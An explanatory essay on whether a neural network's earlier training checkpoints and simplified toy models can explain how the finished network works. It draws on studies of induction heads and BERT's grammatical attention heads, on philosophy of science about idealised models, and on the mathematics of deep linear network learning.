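# Do early training checkpoints and toy models explain trained neural networks?

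## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions of these numbers, and reading them gives little idea of how the network arrives at an answer. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside such networks, therefore often study copies of a network saved earlier in its training, or a much smaller and simpler network. They then apply what they found to the large finished network. Sometimes the finding holds there, but sometimes it describes only how the finished network developed or how a different network works.

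Induction heads illustrate this reasoning. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described them in language models with only two layers, which are small enough to explain almost completely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then analysed 34 models throughout training. In models with more than one layer, the heads formed during a short window early on. The models gained most of their in-context learning in the same window. The study measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicted the 500th token (word or piece of a word) of a text than the 50th. The researchers proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, but called their evidence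 preliminary and indirect. Anyone who says outright that induction heads explain a large, fully trained model is extrapolating both from two layers to possibly hundreds and from an early window to the end of training.

### Weights, checkpoints and seeds

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, which set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the weights start out random and change through trillions of tiny tweaks as the model repeatedly tries to predict the next word of a text. The tweaks depend on the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If θ stands for all the weights,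 L for the loss on a batch of examples and η for the step size, one step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

This rule does not refer to mechanisms, so a structure that lowered the loss at step 20,000 is still in use at step one million only if the later steps happened to leave it in place.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one point in training. The finished model is the network at the end of the training being studied, which may be pretraining (the long first stage on general text) or fine-tuning (a shorter stage that adapts the network to a task or a way of answering). The last checkpoint of pretraining is therefore the finished model in a study of pretraining but an early checkpoint in a study of fine-tuning. Developmental evidence is evidence from a series of checkpoints rather than from the finished model alone.

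Two runs with the same data and design still differ in their seed, which sets the random starting weights and data order. Repeating a run with many seeds shows which results the training setup reliably produces and which are accidents of one run. Companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints for the largest models, and Naomi Saphra, a researcher on training dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that a second training run of a large model is even rarer. Most developmental work relies on open collections such as Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints and training data, and MultiBERTs, a set of repeated runs of the older language model BERT.

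Much of that work concerns phase transitions, meaning rapid qualitative changes in a network's behaviour or internals. The term comes from physics, but researchers in this area mostly use it loosely. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) give a working definition in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. For a measured curve f and a chosen interval Δ, the break is at the time t where [f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)] is largest, which is roughly where the curve accelerates most. Because the formula returns a point for any curve, even a gentle one, it can't prove that there was a jump and only locates one that is already visible.

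### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions: for each token, a head computes a set of weightings over the tokens it can see and brings in a mixture of information from them in those proportions. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that was already there, so that after each layer

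new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require both that the direction match the property and that changing the activation along it change the network's behaviour. The mechanism of a behaviour is the set of internal parts and steps that cause it. A circuit is the set of connected components that implements a mechanism. For example, an attention head and the head it feeds in a later layer can form a circuit.

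The parts of a transformer add their outputs together, so a researcher can remove one part's contribution and let the rest run, which is called ablation. If accuracy on a task collapses when an attention head is removed, the network needed that head for the task. The result holds for the checkpoint tested, and Barez and colleagues warn against extending it to others, because a capability can persist through training while the components that carry it change.

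### Two indirect routes

Researchers can study a trained network through its own earlier checkpoints or through a separate, simpler system. Explaining the finished network from an early checkpoint assumes persistence, meaning that the mechanism seen early still produces the behavior at the end of training. Explaining it from a simpler system assumes transfer, meaning that what holds in the simple system also holds in the large network.

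Either assumption can fail without the other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gives an example that involves no change of size, from a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial labelling task. At the end of training, the researchers cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, and accuracy fell by only 0.01%, to 99.98%. The same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that the first-layer heads were helping to lower the loss at that stage. An explanation based on those checkpoints would therefore have included a direct contribution from these heads that the finished network no longer needed.

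The simpler systems come in quite different kinds, and it matters which one a claim rests on.

Solvable mathematical models are simple enough that researchers can prove what training does. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the time until it appeared grew with the square of the input's length. Few results about neural networks are this exact, but the proof covers only that transformer and task, so any claim about ordinary language models needs further evidence.

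Toy models are simplified networks, usually built for an artificial task such as basic arithmetic. They train by ordinary gradient descent, and researchers keep them small enough to analyze completely. Researchers know the correct answer for every input and can often write down candidate algorithms in advance, which nobody can do for English prose.

Small language models learn from ordinary text, as large ones do, but have far fewer weights. They are not toy models in this sense, because they weren't built to be fully understood and mostly aren't. Generalizing to a large language model takes a smaller leap from a small language model than from a toy model, because the kind of data stays the same. Anthropic's two-layer models fall between the two categories because they are language models, but the researchers left out the MLPs to make the mathematics tractable.

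### What "explain" can mean

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call for a science of training dynamics and distinguish three questions: what a model computes, why those computations developed, and how to instil a particular mechanism. Suppose, as in an example from Saphra, that a neuron is active when a model is about to produce French, and that increasing its activation makes the model produce more French.

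That finding helps explain how the network produces its output now. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes such work as linking particular components and patterns of activation to specific capacities by intervening on them, rather than only observing which outputs follow which inputs. Explaining where the neuron came from is a separate task, which would involve identifying the properties of the data and of gradient descent that produced it, and whatever had to be in place before it. A developer may also want to know what change to the training would have produced a network without that neuron, or one that handles French by other means.

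Biologists have long separated similar questions. In 1963, Niko Tinbergen proposed that fully understanding an animal's behaviour requires answering four questions, about its mechanism, development, function and evolution. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies this scheme to AI. There, the question of mechanism is what inside the machine causes the behaviour, and the question of development is which engineering methods, including the training data and architecture, gave the machine that behaviour. This version of "development" covers both the history of a mechanism and the factors that would have changed it if altered.

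Researchers can have either of the two without the other. A series of checkpoints may show exactly when a structure formed without showing what would have prevented it. Conversely, Barez and colleagues report an experiment with models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) in which filtering the pretraining text kept the models from acquiring knowledge related to biological hazards. The experimenters learned what to change in training without needing to know how the unfiltered model stores or uses that knowledge.

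*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability, which looks for networks' internal mechanisms, has generally prioritized describing what trained networks have learned over explaining how and why they learn it.

Prediction is different from explanation. Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to earlier training runs, forecast a model's loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and computing budget, without reference to features or circuits. Biderman and colleagues regard successful prediction as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, since a fitted curve can predict a property without showing what drives it. They say the same of training recipes, since a search over enough configurations might find one that yields a desired property without showing why it works. So even if a small model's behavior correctly predicts a large one's,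 the two may work in different ways.

### Six kinds of evidence

Naomi Saphra's essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes three kinds of evidence for a link between an internal structure and an ability. Observational evidence comes from looking at a model without intervening, correlational evidence from natural variation across many models, and causal evidence from an experimental intervention. Each kind can come from finished models or from training.

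| | From the finished model | Over the course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | The structure exists in a model that has the ability | The structure appears before, with or after the ability |
| Correlational | Models with more of the structure have more of the ability | Runs that form the structure earlier gain the ability earlier |
| Causal | The finished model depends on the structure when it runs | Blocking or hastening the structure blocks or hastens the ability |

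Her test case is BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words in sentences. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One head, for instance, attends from a verb to its object. Does this structure contribute to BERT's grasp of grammar?

Work on finished models in 2019 found that such heads exist. Some claims need only this kind of evidence. Saphra grants in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that a static model is enough to show that particular neurons activate when particular properties are present. But finding the heads cannot show that BERT uses them, because they might be a side effect of training.

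Across 25 MultiBERTs trained from different seeds, the strength of the grammatical attention pattern did not correlate significantly with the loss or with scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Saphra does not take this as a refutation, because the pattern may have varied too little between seeds for any effect to be detected.

Ablation suggested the opposite, because removing the grammatical heads from a finished model damaged it more than removing other heads. Chen and colleagues consider this weak evidence too. Removing a component may do harm because it is entangled with the rest of the network, even if the network could have worked without it. Ablation can also miss a structure that the finished model no longer needs but could not have learned without.

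The checkpoints also showed the order of events. About 20,000 steps into training, the grammatical attention pattern rose abruptly while the loss dropped steeply, and BLiMP scores jumped just after. Such timing can rule out a hypothesis, because a structure that forms only after an ability cannot have produced it, but it cannot confirm one, because a third change might have caused both. The correlational cell for the course of training stays empty in the BERT case. Chen and colleagues' three runs could have done little to fill it, since the rise came at a consistent time in each.

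They then changed training by adding a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention to grammatical neighbours. The pattern and the grammatical ability both arrived earlier with the reward. When attention to neighbours was penalised, the pattern never rose and BLiMP scores stayed poor throughout. This is the best evidence of the six that the ability develops through the structure. However, the penalty also worsened the model's overall loss in the long run, so its effect was not confined to grammar.

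The columns of the table correspond to different senses of "explain". An ablation on the finished model gives evidence about how it works now, but little about how it came to work that way. Interventions on training give evidence about how a structure arose and what a different training run would have produced, but they do not by themselves show that the finished model still relies on that structure. A claim about both how the model works and how it developed therefore needs evidence from both columns.

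Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning separately for small and large models. They rated it strong and causal in small models without MLPs, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational in large models. They argued that the small-model findings extend to large models because many of the relevant measurements change smoothly with size, and a shared mechanism is the simplest explanation. This argument is weaker if two different mechanisms could have produced the same smooth curves.

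## The arguments for and against explaining by origin or by simplification

Anyone who has a finished model's weights can study it directly, by feeding it any input and switching off any part. Researchers who study its earlier checkpoints or a toy model instead have to explain what this adds. The argument for checkpoints depends on which traces of training remain in the finished network, and the argument for toy models on which of the network's properties they preserve.

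### The argument from origins

Naomi Saphra made the case for checkpoints in her 2023 essay in The Gradient. By "interpretability creationism" she means analysing only the final state of a model and ignoring how training produced it. She compares it to an old belief about cuckoos. For centuries, she writes, Europeans took a bird that fed a cuckoo's chick for a generous host, and it would have been hard to recognise the bird as a dupe without considering how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

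1. Training leaves structures in a finished model that do no work there.
2. Tests on the finished model alone can mistake these structures for working parts.
3. The course of training helps to tell the working parts from the rest.
4. Researchers should therefore study how a model developed as well as how it ended up.

Biology has many leftovers and by-products. Saphra mentions the human tailbone, which lost its original function, and junk DNA, which makes up most of the genome without influencing the body. Training could produce something similar in networks. Language models at first behave much like n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words just before it, and they show more complex linguistic patterns only later. Parts that served the early strategy may remain after the model has stopped relying on it. Gradient descent can leave a structure in place if it does neither good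 nor harm, because removing it would not lower the loss. Many training recipes shrink all the weights slightly at each step, which weakens unused structures, but some may survive to the end of training.

Biderman and colleagues cite a documented case from image classifiers, where neurons that responded to a single class of image turned out to be a harmful remnant of early training. How common such remnants are is less clear. The description of the podcast episode *Training Is Nothing Like Learning with Naomi Saphra (Harvard)* credits Saphra with the view that many of the structures researchers find in trained models are vestigial, though her argument requires only that some are.

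Tests on the finished model may fail to expose these structures. As with BERT's grammatical heads, finding a part does not show that the model uses it. Ablation and similar interventions provide better evidence of use, but Saphra gives two reasons for caution. Researchers can often make only slight changes to specific units, which may miss the way features interact. An intervention can also put the network into a state that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically whether or not the altered part was central to how it normally works.

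According to Biderman and colleagues, some popular methods give plausible-looking interpretations even of networks with random weights. These include sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate features, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter. An untrained network has learned nothing, so a plausible interpretation alone is not evidence of a learned mechanism. Comparing a trained network with its random starting point, which is in effect the earliest checkpoint, takes very little compute.

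Saphra also gives an example from her own research of using checkpoints to choose between two explanations. Her co-authors had fine-tuned text classifiers many times with different seeds, and the models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that each run had entered a separate basin, a region of weight settings with low loss from which training does not easily escape. But one cluster might have contained slower runs that would have joined the other later. The finished models were consistent with both explanations, but checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on. Runs could therefore get trapped, although some did cross to the better cluster.

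This example is a little too favourable to her case, because the question was about training. Her discussion of grammar is a harder test, since it concerns how a finished model works. Researchers have found that words close together in a sentence's grammatical tree also have similar internal representations, and have concluded that the model processes sentences hierarchically. However, the words in "football match" may have similar representations just because they often occur together. Saphra thinks evidence from training makes the hierarchical account more credible for some models, because they encode local information early and learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. This is evidence that the models built long relations from short ones during training, but it doesn't settle whether the finished models still process sentences that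 way.

The argument also has a gap, because even if tests on the finished model can mislead, the better evidence researchers need does not have to come from training. Biderman and colleagues themselves recommend a test that needs no checkpoints, in which researchers try the model on unfamiliar inputs where the supposed mechanism would still work but the rival shortcuts would fail. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, similarly suggest mapping how a model behaves in edge cases and where it breaks down, because different algorithms produce different patterns of behaviour. Checkpoints are therefore one remedy among several, and where they are public they take little effort to use.

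### Origin and present function

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring what something is now from where it came from. The word "salary" comes from the Latin for salt, but knowing this doesn't help anyone understand what a salary is. Explaining a finished model only by its early checkpoints is the same mistake.

The objection is especially strong for neural networks because a model's weights determine the probabilities it computes for any input. If two training runs ended with the same weights, the finished models would work in the same way, however different their histories. Facts about training can therefore be evidence about the mechanism, but they are not part of it.

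Checkpoints alone can't establish even that a structure is vestigial, meaning that it once had a role and no longer does. They can show the earlier role, but only a test of the finished model can show that the role is gone.

The biologist Ernst Mayr drew a coarser distinction than Tinbergen's, between proximate causes, which operate within a living animal, and ultimate causes, which lie in the evolution of its species. A songbird flies south in autumn because the shortening days change its hormones. It also flies south because, among its ancestors, the birds that left before winter had more surviving young. Both explanations can be true, and a physiologist who explains the hormones isn't wrong to leave out the ancestors. Biderman and colleagues use Mayr's term when they complain that most mechanistic interpretability neglects the "ultimate cause" of the structures it finds. They may well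 be right that too few researchers study how these structures arose, but that doesn't make existing explanations of how the structures work wrong.

The comparison with evolution is also loose, as Saphra acknowledges. A checkpoint is the same network earlier in training, so it resembles an embryo more than an ancestor. Its features may still disappear by the end of training, as a human embryo's tail does before birth.

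Saphra's proposal is modest enough to avoid most of these objections. She wants researchers to supplement their analysis of a finished model by repeating it at several intermediate checkpoints. She accepts that causal claims require interventions, and points out that biologists who study antibiotic resistance deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for a natural experiment. She also accepts that some claims need no history. Even ancient people, she writes, could see the purpose of many organs, such as eyes for seeing and hearts for pumping blood. Her last example, "and brains are refrigerators", is a joke about Aristotle's belief that the brain cooled the blood, which shows that a function can seem obvious and still be wrong.

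On this reading, researchers can use a model's training history to check claims about its present mechanism, but not to replace them. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain attention head produces an ability in the finished model, but the checkpoints show that the head formed long after the ability did. Something else must have produced the ability at first. The head may have taken over since, so the hypothesis is not refuted, but the researcher now has to look for evidence of that change and for whatever the head replaced.

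The cuckoo example fits this modest version better than the strong one. A naturalist with no theory of evolution could have discovered the host's loss by counting its evicted chicks, but the theory gave naturalists a reason to doubt the pleasing story and count them.

### The wider case for studying training

Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, want to explain why a model developed a behaviour, not only check explanations of the finished model. They think that asking why a model gave a certain output for a certain input has limited scientific value, though it has some use, for instance to companies that must show their products comply with rules. An account of the training process applies to every model that the process produces, while an account of one finished model may apply to only one set of weights.

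They criticize "fixing it in post", a film-making phrase that in AI means correcting a model's faults after training instead of finding out where they came from. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was still biased. With a good theory of training, developers would know what data to use in the first place. No such theory exists yet. Even when developers want something as simple as a certain share of women among pictures of a given profession, training on data with that share does not produce it.

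The researchers propose to measure progress by what a theory of training lets people do. The easiest task is to predict a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it starts. It is harder to notice during a run that something is going wrong and correct it. Designing a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property is harder still. Their example of a good prediction is one Darwin made in 1862, when he examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long and concluded that a moth with a tongue that long must exist. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

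Biderman and colleagues answer four groups of opponents. Some engineers think that experiments, benchmarks and fixes are enough as long as systems keep improving. Biderman and colleagues reply that these gains are real but fragile, because without a theory success at one scale is weak evidence of success at the next. Others think networks are too complex, or training too random, for any useful theory. They reply that thermodynamics and genetics use statistics to describe random processes, and that developers can already predict some results from partial regularities such as scaling laws.

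A newer argument is that AI systems can take over the research, so humans need not understand the results as long as the models get better. Biderman and colleagues object that this would produce models faster without anyone understanding how they fail. Some safety researchers also argue that fixes after training reduce harm now, while a theory may take years. Biderman and colleagues accept that such fixes are often necessary, but blame reliance on them for recurring failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

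None of these opponents holds that researchers can explain a finished model from the finished model alone, so someone could accept all four replies and still believe that. The paper answers this view only with its examples of misleading results. In one example, a group of researchers found that class-selective neurons damaged performance, and a later group traced the neurons to early training. The training history contributed an explanation of why networks had them.

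### The argument from simplification

Unlike a checkpoint, a toy model is a different network from the one under study. Its defenders argue that researchers can understand it completely and test hypotheses on it with little compute. They also argue that if a phenomenon still appears in the toy model, it did not depend on what the researchers removed.

A very small case shows what complete understanding can look like. Take a transformer with a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs. It is tempting to describe it as a list of rules of the form "if this token came earlier and that one is current, raise the score of this next token", where each rule adds a fixed amount. Now suppose the network has to learn four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. After the Q, it must choose between T and F. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which an earlier A, B, C or D raises the score of T relative to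 F. To get all four strings right, the rules must satisfy

a + c > 0, b + d > 0, a + d < 0 and b + c < 0.

Adding the two positive sums gives a + b + c + d > 0, and adding the two negative ones gives a + b + c + d < 0. No list of such rules can do the task. (A fixed preference triggered by the Q itself would add the same amount to every sum and would not help.)

Yet two attention heads in one layer can do it. One head attends to B if the string contains a B, and otherwise to the second letter. It therefore reads the second letter only in strings that begin with A, where it favours T after C and F after D. The other head attends to A if there is one, reads the second letter only in strings that begin with B, and has the opposite preferences. This works because a head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others, a constraint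 that the list of rules omits.

In a network this simple, a few lines of algebra can prove that a plausible explanation is incomplete. Nobody could do the same for a large language model trained on ordinary prose. But the example also shows that a small network is not necessarily easy to understand.

Toy models also take little compute to train. Biderman and colleagues describe a study that trained hundreds of small models and correlated their attention patterns with how they behaved on unfamiliar inputs.

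The claim about survival is the most important of the three because it is supposed to justify applying a finding from the toy model to the large one. It is partly sound. Anthropic's researchers found induction heads in models without MLPs, so an induction head can form without MLPs. But MLPs may still contribute to the same behaviour in a model that has them.

### How it could work and how it does work

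Philosophers of science have long discussed the same problem in physics and economics. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) describe toy models as extremely simple and strongly idealised, and ask why anyone should regard them as more than "mathematized science fiction". Their answer depends partly on whether the model is based on a well-confirmed theory.

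A model of the solar system that contains only the sun and one planet still predicts roughly the right orbit, an ellipse. Physicists can also use Newton's mechanics to add the other planets and the moons and calculate a more accurate orbit. Reutlinger and colleagues therefore accept that the model gives "how-actually" understanding, meaning it explains how the planet really moves.

In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two groups of agents start at random positions on a grid, and each agent moves to a nearby empty spot if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group. After a few steps the grid is segregated. The model leaves out income and education, and no established theory predicts how much difference they would make. So the model gives "how-possibly" understanding. It shows that segregation can arise without strongly racist attitudes, but not that it arose this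 way in Chicago or Detroit.

Toy networks fall somewhere between the sun-and-planet model and Schelling's grid. They look like the first because gradient descent trains them just as it trains large models, and developers know the architecture of both in full. But knowing the training rule does not tell anyone which mechanism will form once ordinary text and more layers are restored, and in that respect toy networks are closer to Schelling's grid. Until someone has looked inside a large model, it is safer to assume that toy networks show only how it could work. Reutlinger and colleagues also restrict their account to mathematical models and exclude physical ones such as simple laboratory organisms. A trained toy network has something in common with those organisms, so the account applies to it only by analogy.

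The reason for a simplification also affects what would justify it. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as deliberately introducing distortion into a scientific theory, and Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that the three kinds of idealisation need separate justifications. Scientists use Galilean idealisation to make a problem tractable, usually hoping to remove the distortion later. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. In the third kind, scientists use several models that distort the same system in different ways, because no single model serves every purpose.

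Anthropic left out MLPs for tractability, so the omission is Galilean and isn't evidence about whether MLPs matter. A researcher who claims that a toy model contains everything essential is making a minimalist claim and needs evidence that the missing parts are irrelevant. Williams and colleagues come close to the multiple-models view. They argue that a network has no single correct breakdown into parts, and that researchers should choose a breakdown based on what they want to predict or change.

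Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use examples from physics to argue that scientists can justify inferences from idealised models by procedures that stop short of reversing every simplification. They argue that philosophers who demand full reversal have set an unrealistically high standard. Researchers who study toy neural networks are well placed to use such procedures, because they can put MLPs or natural text back one at a time, retrain the network and check whether the mechanism is still there.

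Adding the missing parts back to a toy model makes it harder to understand. According to Reutlinger and colleagues, a scientist understands a phenomenon through a model only if the model explains it and the scientist can grasp the model. Their example is a realistic simulation of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, which is probably too complex for anyone to grasp in this sense. A toy network with all the missing parts restored would be another large model that needs explaining.

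### Can a caricature explain?

Some philosophers think a model can explain its target without closely resembling it. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) claim that certain models explain because there is an account of why the details they leave out make no difference.

Their main example is a model of flowing liquid in which particles hop between points on a hexagonal grid. Real liquids are very different from this, yet after averaging over many particles the model reproduces the way a liquid flows through a pipe. Physicists can explain this using the renormalisation group, a mathematical procedure that repeatedly replaces clusters of neighbouring elements with their average and so discards small-scale detail. Systems that end up at the same fixed point under this procedure belong to the same universality class and behave alike at large scales. The grid model and the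 liquid belong to the same class, whose members share locality, conservation and symmetry. Their other features are irrelevant to the flow.

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raised several objections. If the grid explains the liquid because they share a class, the liquid should equally explain the grid, which no physicist believes. Sharing a class also looks like just another common feature, and Batterman and Rice had denied that common features make the model explanatory. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice, arguing that they wanted to explain why many different systems show the same pattern, not why one liquid behaves as it does. On this defence, without the renormalisation argument the match between grid and liquid could be a coincidence, and the grid would explain nothing about any particular liquid. *Minimal Models and the Generalized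 Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) sides with the critics, arguing that the renormalisation group cannot by itself show why the omitted details are irrelevant, and that shared features are enough to account for what such models explain.

Both sides of this dispute can accept that a model doesn't explain a system merely by behaving like it, and for toy networks this point matters more than which side is right. The researcher also has to show either that the omitted details are irrelevant or that the features that produce the behaviour are present in both systems. No counterpart to the renormalisation argument shows that the details omitted from Anthropic's two-layer models are irrelevant, so a claim about larger models has to rest on finding the shared features in them.

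### Objections to toy models and the replies

One objection is that how-possibly explanations have little value. Reutlinger and colleagues attribute this view to the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who treat a theory that is merely intelligible as no better than astrology. Reutlinger and colleagues reply that the dispute is sometimes about what is possible. Schelling's grid refutes the claim that segregation must come from racist attitudes, and a toy network can likewise refute a claim that some ability requires a large model.

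They also defend toy models as a way to develop better ones. Their example is a model of incomes in which pairs of agents pool all their money and split it at random. A later version, in which the agents could save part of their money, matched real income data more closely.

Critics also worry that the choice of toy models is biased. Researchers pick tasks with known answers and networks small enough to take apart, so they will tend to find neat mechanisms whether or not these are typical. Critics also worry that a toy model can have its conclusion built in. If the designers choose a task that only one algorithm solves well, a network that masters the task will probably contain that algorithm. Reutlinger and colleagues raise a version of this problem for Schelling's model and the income model, where nobody has shown that the omitted factors are irrelevant. Defenders can answer that although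 the designers choose the task and the architecture, gradient descent finds the weights, which can still surprise the designers. This answer supports findings about which algorithm the network learned, but not the assumption that large models face the same task.

Large models are also messier than toy models. Williams and colleagues write that an output often comes from a web of small routines that have proved useful across many tasks, and they note evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated properties. The training data matter too, because a mechanism learned from artificial data may not form on real text. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which the grammatical complexity of the training text determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or superficial shortcuts.

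Researchers often make a large model manageable by testing it only on a narrow task, such as simple sums, but this has its own risks. The components they identify may behave quite differently on ordinary text, which the narrow test would not reveal. With a toy model, researchers can examine everything the network was trained to do, so they are less likely to be wrong about the toy itself. The main uncertainty is then whether their findings apply to the large model, and that uncertainty is plain to everyone.

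### What would change the verdict

Biderman and colleagues reply to sceptics about theory that the key question is whether theories of training constrain expectations and guide interventions better than descriptions made afterwards. The paper's case would weaken if such theories kept failing to predict anything beyond the loss, or to help developers decide how to change a run.

Saphra's more modest proposal is that researchers should ask whether the behaviour they analysed changes over training, and whether their account of the model's strategy still makes sense given what happens early on. This check would be redundant if checkpoints almost never changed researchers' conclusions. The most persuasive result in its favour would be an explanation that passed every available test on the finished model, including tests on unfamiliar inputs, but in which checkpoints then led researchers to an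 error that further tests confirmed.

Batterman and Rice would want proof that the toy model and the large model belong to the same class, while their critics would require only that both have the relevant features. Researchers can already apply the standard set by Williams and colleagues, which is to identify the internal components and show that they play a well-defined causal role in the behaviour of the whole system. If the components predicted by a toy model exist in a large one, and altering them changes its behaviour as predicted, the toy model has helped researchers find out how the large model works. If the components are missing, or altering them has no effect, the toy model has described only a way the large model could have worked.

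## Mathematical theories of the order in which networks learn

A few toy networks are simple enough that researchers can calculate the whole course of training without running it and inspecting checkpoints. These calculations explain why networks learn some things long before others, and why the loss often stays nearly flat for a while and then drops suddenly. They explain much less about which internal parts a trained network ends up using.

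### Deep linear networks

Most neural networks apply a nonlinear step after each layer, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Deep linear networks leave this step out. With two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, the output for an input x is

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

Multiplying two matrices gives another matrix, so a single layer of weights could compute any function that a two-layer linear network computes. The second layer does, however, change how the network learns.

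*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network of this kind that learns facts about living things. The input is an item (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and the output is a list of its properties, such as being able to move or having petals. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into modes. Each mode links a pattern of items to a pattern of properties, and its singular value, s, measures the strength of that link in the data. The mode that separates animals from plants has a larger singular value than the modes that separate the bird from the fish or the tree from the flower.

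The derivation assumes that the training steps are very small, that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and that the weights start close to zero. Each mode then develops independently of the others. Let c be the strength with which the first layer carries a mode and d the strength with which the second layer does. The whole network carries the mode with strength a = cd, and training should bring a up to s. The error for this mode is ½(s − cd)², and gradient descent gives

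τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd),

where τ is a constant that is larger when the training steps are smaller. The product rule turns these into τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a). Training leaves c² − d² unchanged while c and d both grow, so if both start small they soon become nearly equal. Then c² + d² is close to 2cd, which is 2a, and the equation becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Its solution is an S-shaped curve. If the mode starts at strength a₀, it reaches half its final strength at time

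t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

Suppose that two modes both start at 0.001, one with s = 4 and the other with s = 1. The strong mode reaches half strength at (τ/8) ln 3999, or about 1.04τ, and the weak one at (τ/2) ln 999, or about 3.45τ. When the strong mode reaches half strength, the weak one is still below 1% of its final strength. A checkpoint saved then would contain the distinction between animals and plants but almost nothing of the distinction between birds and fish.

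### Plateaus and sudden drops

The rate of change, 2a(s − a), is small when a is near zero, even though the error is largest then, because gradient descent corrects each layer in proportion to the weight in the other layer, and both weights start tiny. As the weights grow, the corrections grow too, until little error remains in the mode.

In the example with two modes, the total loss is ½(4 − a₁)² + ½(1 − a₂)². It starts at about 8.5, falls steeply around time τ and then stays a little below 0.5 until about 2τ. It falls towards zero only when the weak mode starts to grow quickly. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait before each rise. If both modes start at 0.000001, they reach half strength at about 1.90τ and 6.91τ, so the gap between them roughly doubles, but each rise takes as long as before. Saxe and colleagues show that as the starting weights shrink towards zero, the rise can become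 arbitrarily short compared with the wait.

On a plateau, the network is close to a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. At c = d = 0, for instance, raising both weights together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. Training slows near one saddle point, then the network learns a mode and moves toward the next saddle point. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

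A sudden drop in the loss therefore does not by itself show that a network has found a new kind of algorithm. Here the same equation governs the plateau and the drop, and the network only adds another linear mode.

A network with one layer of weights learns its modes all together. The strength b of each mode follows τ db/dt = s − b, where s is the mode's singular value, so every mode that starts at zero reaches half its final strength at about 0.69τ, whatever its singular value. Given enough time, this network computes the same function as the deep network, so the finished function alone is not enough to tell whether a network learned its modes one after another or all together.

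For part of its training, the deep network also predicts more and more strongly that a salmon can fly. Some animals fly, so the broad modes raise this prediction for every animal, and it falls only once the network learns the weaker mode that separates birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues prove that the single-layer network never makes this kind of mistake. A checkpoint of the deep network saved while this prediction is strong would show an association between salmon and flying that the finished network doesn't have.

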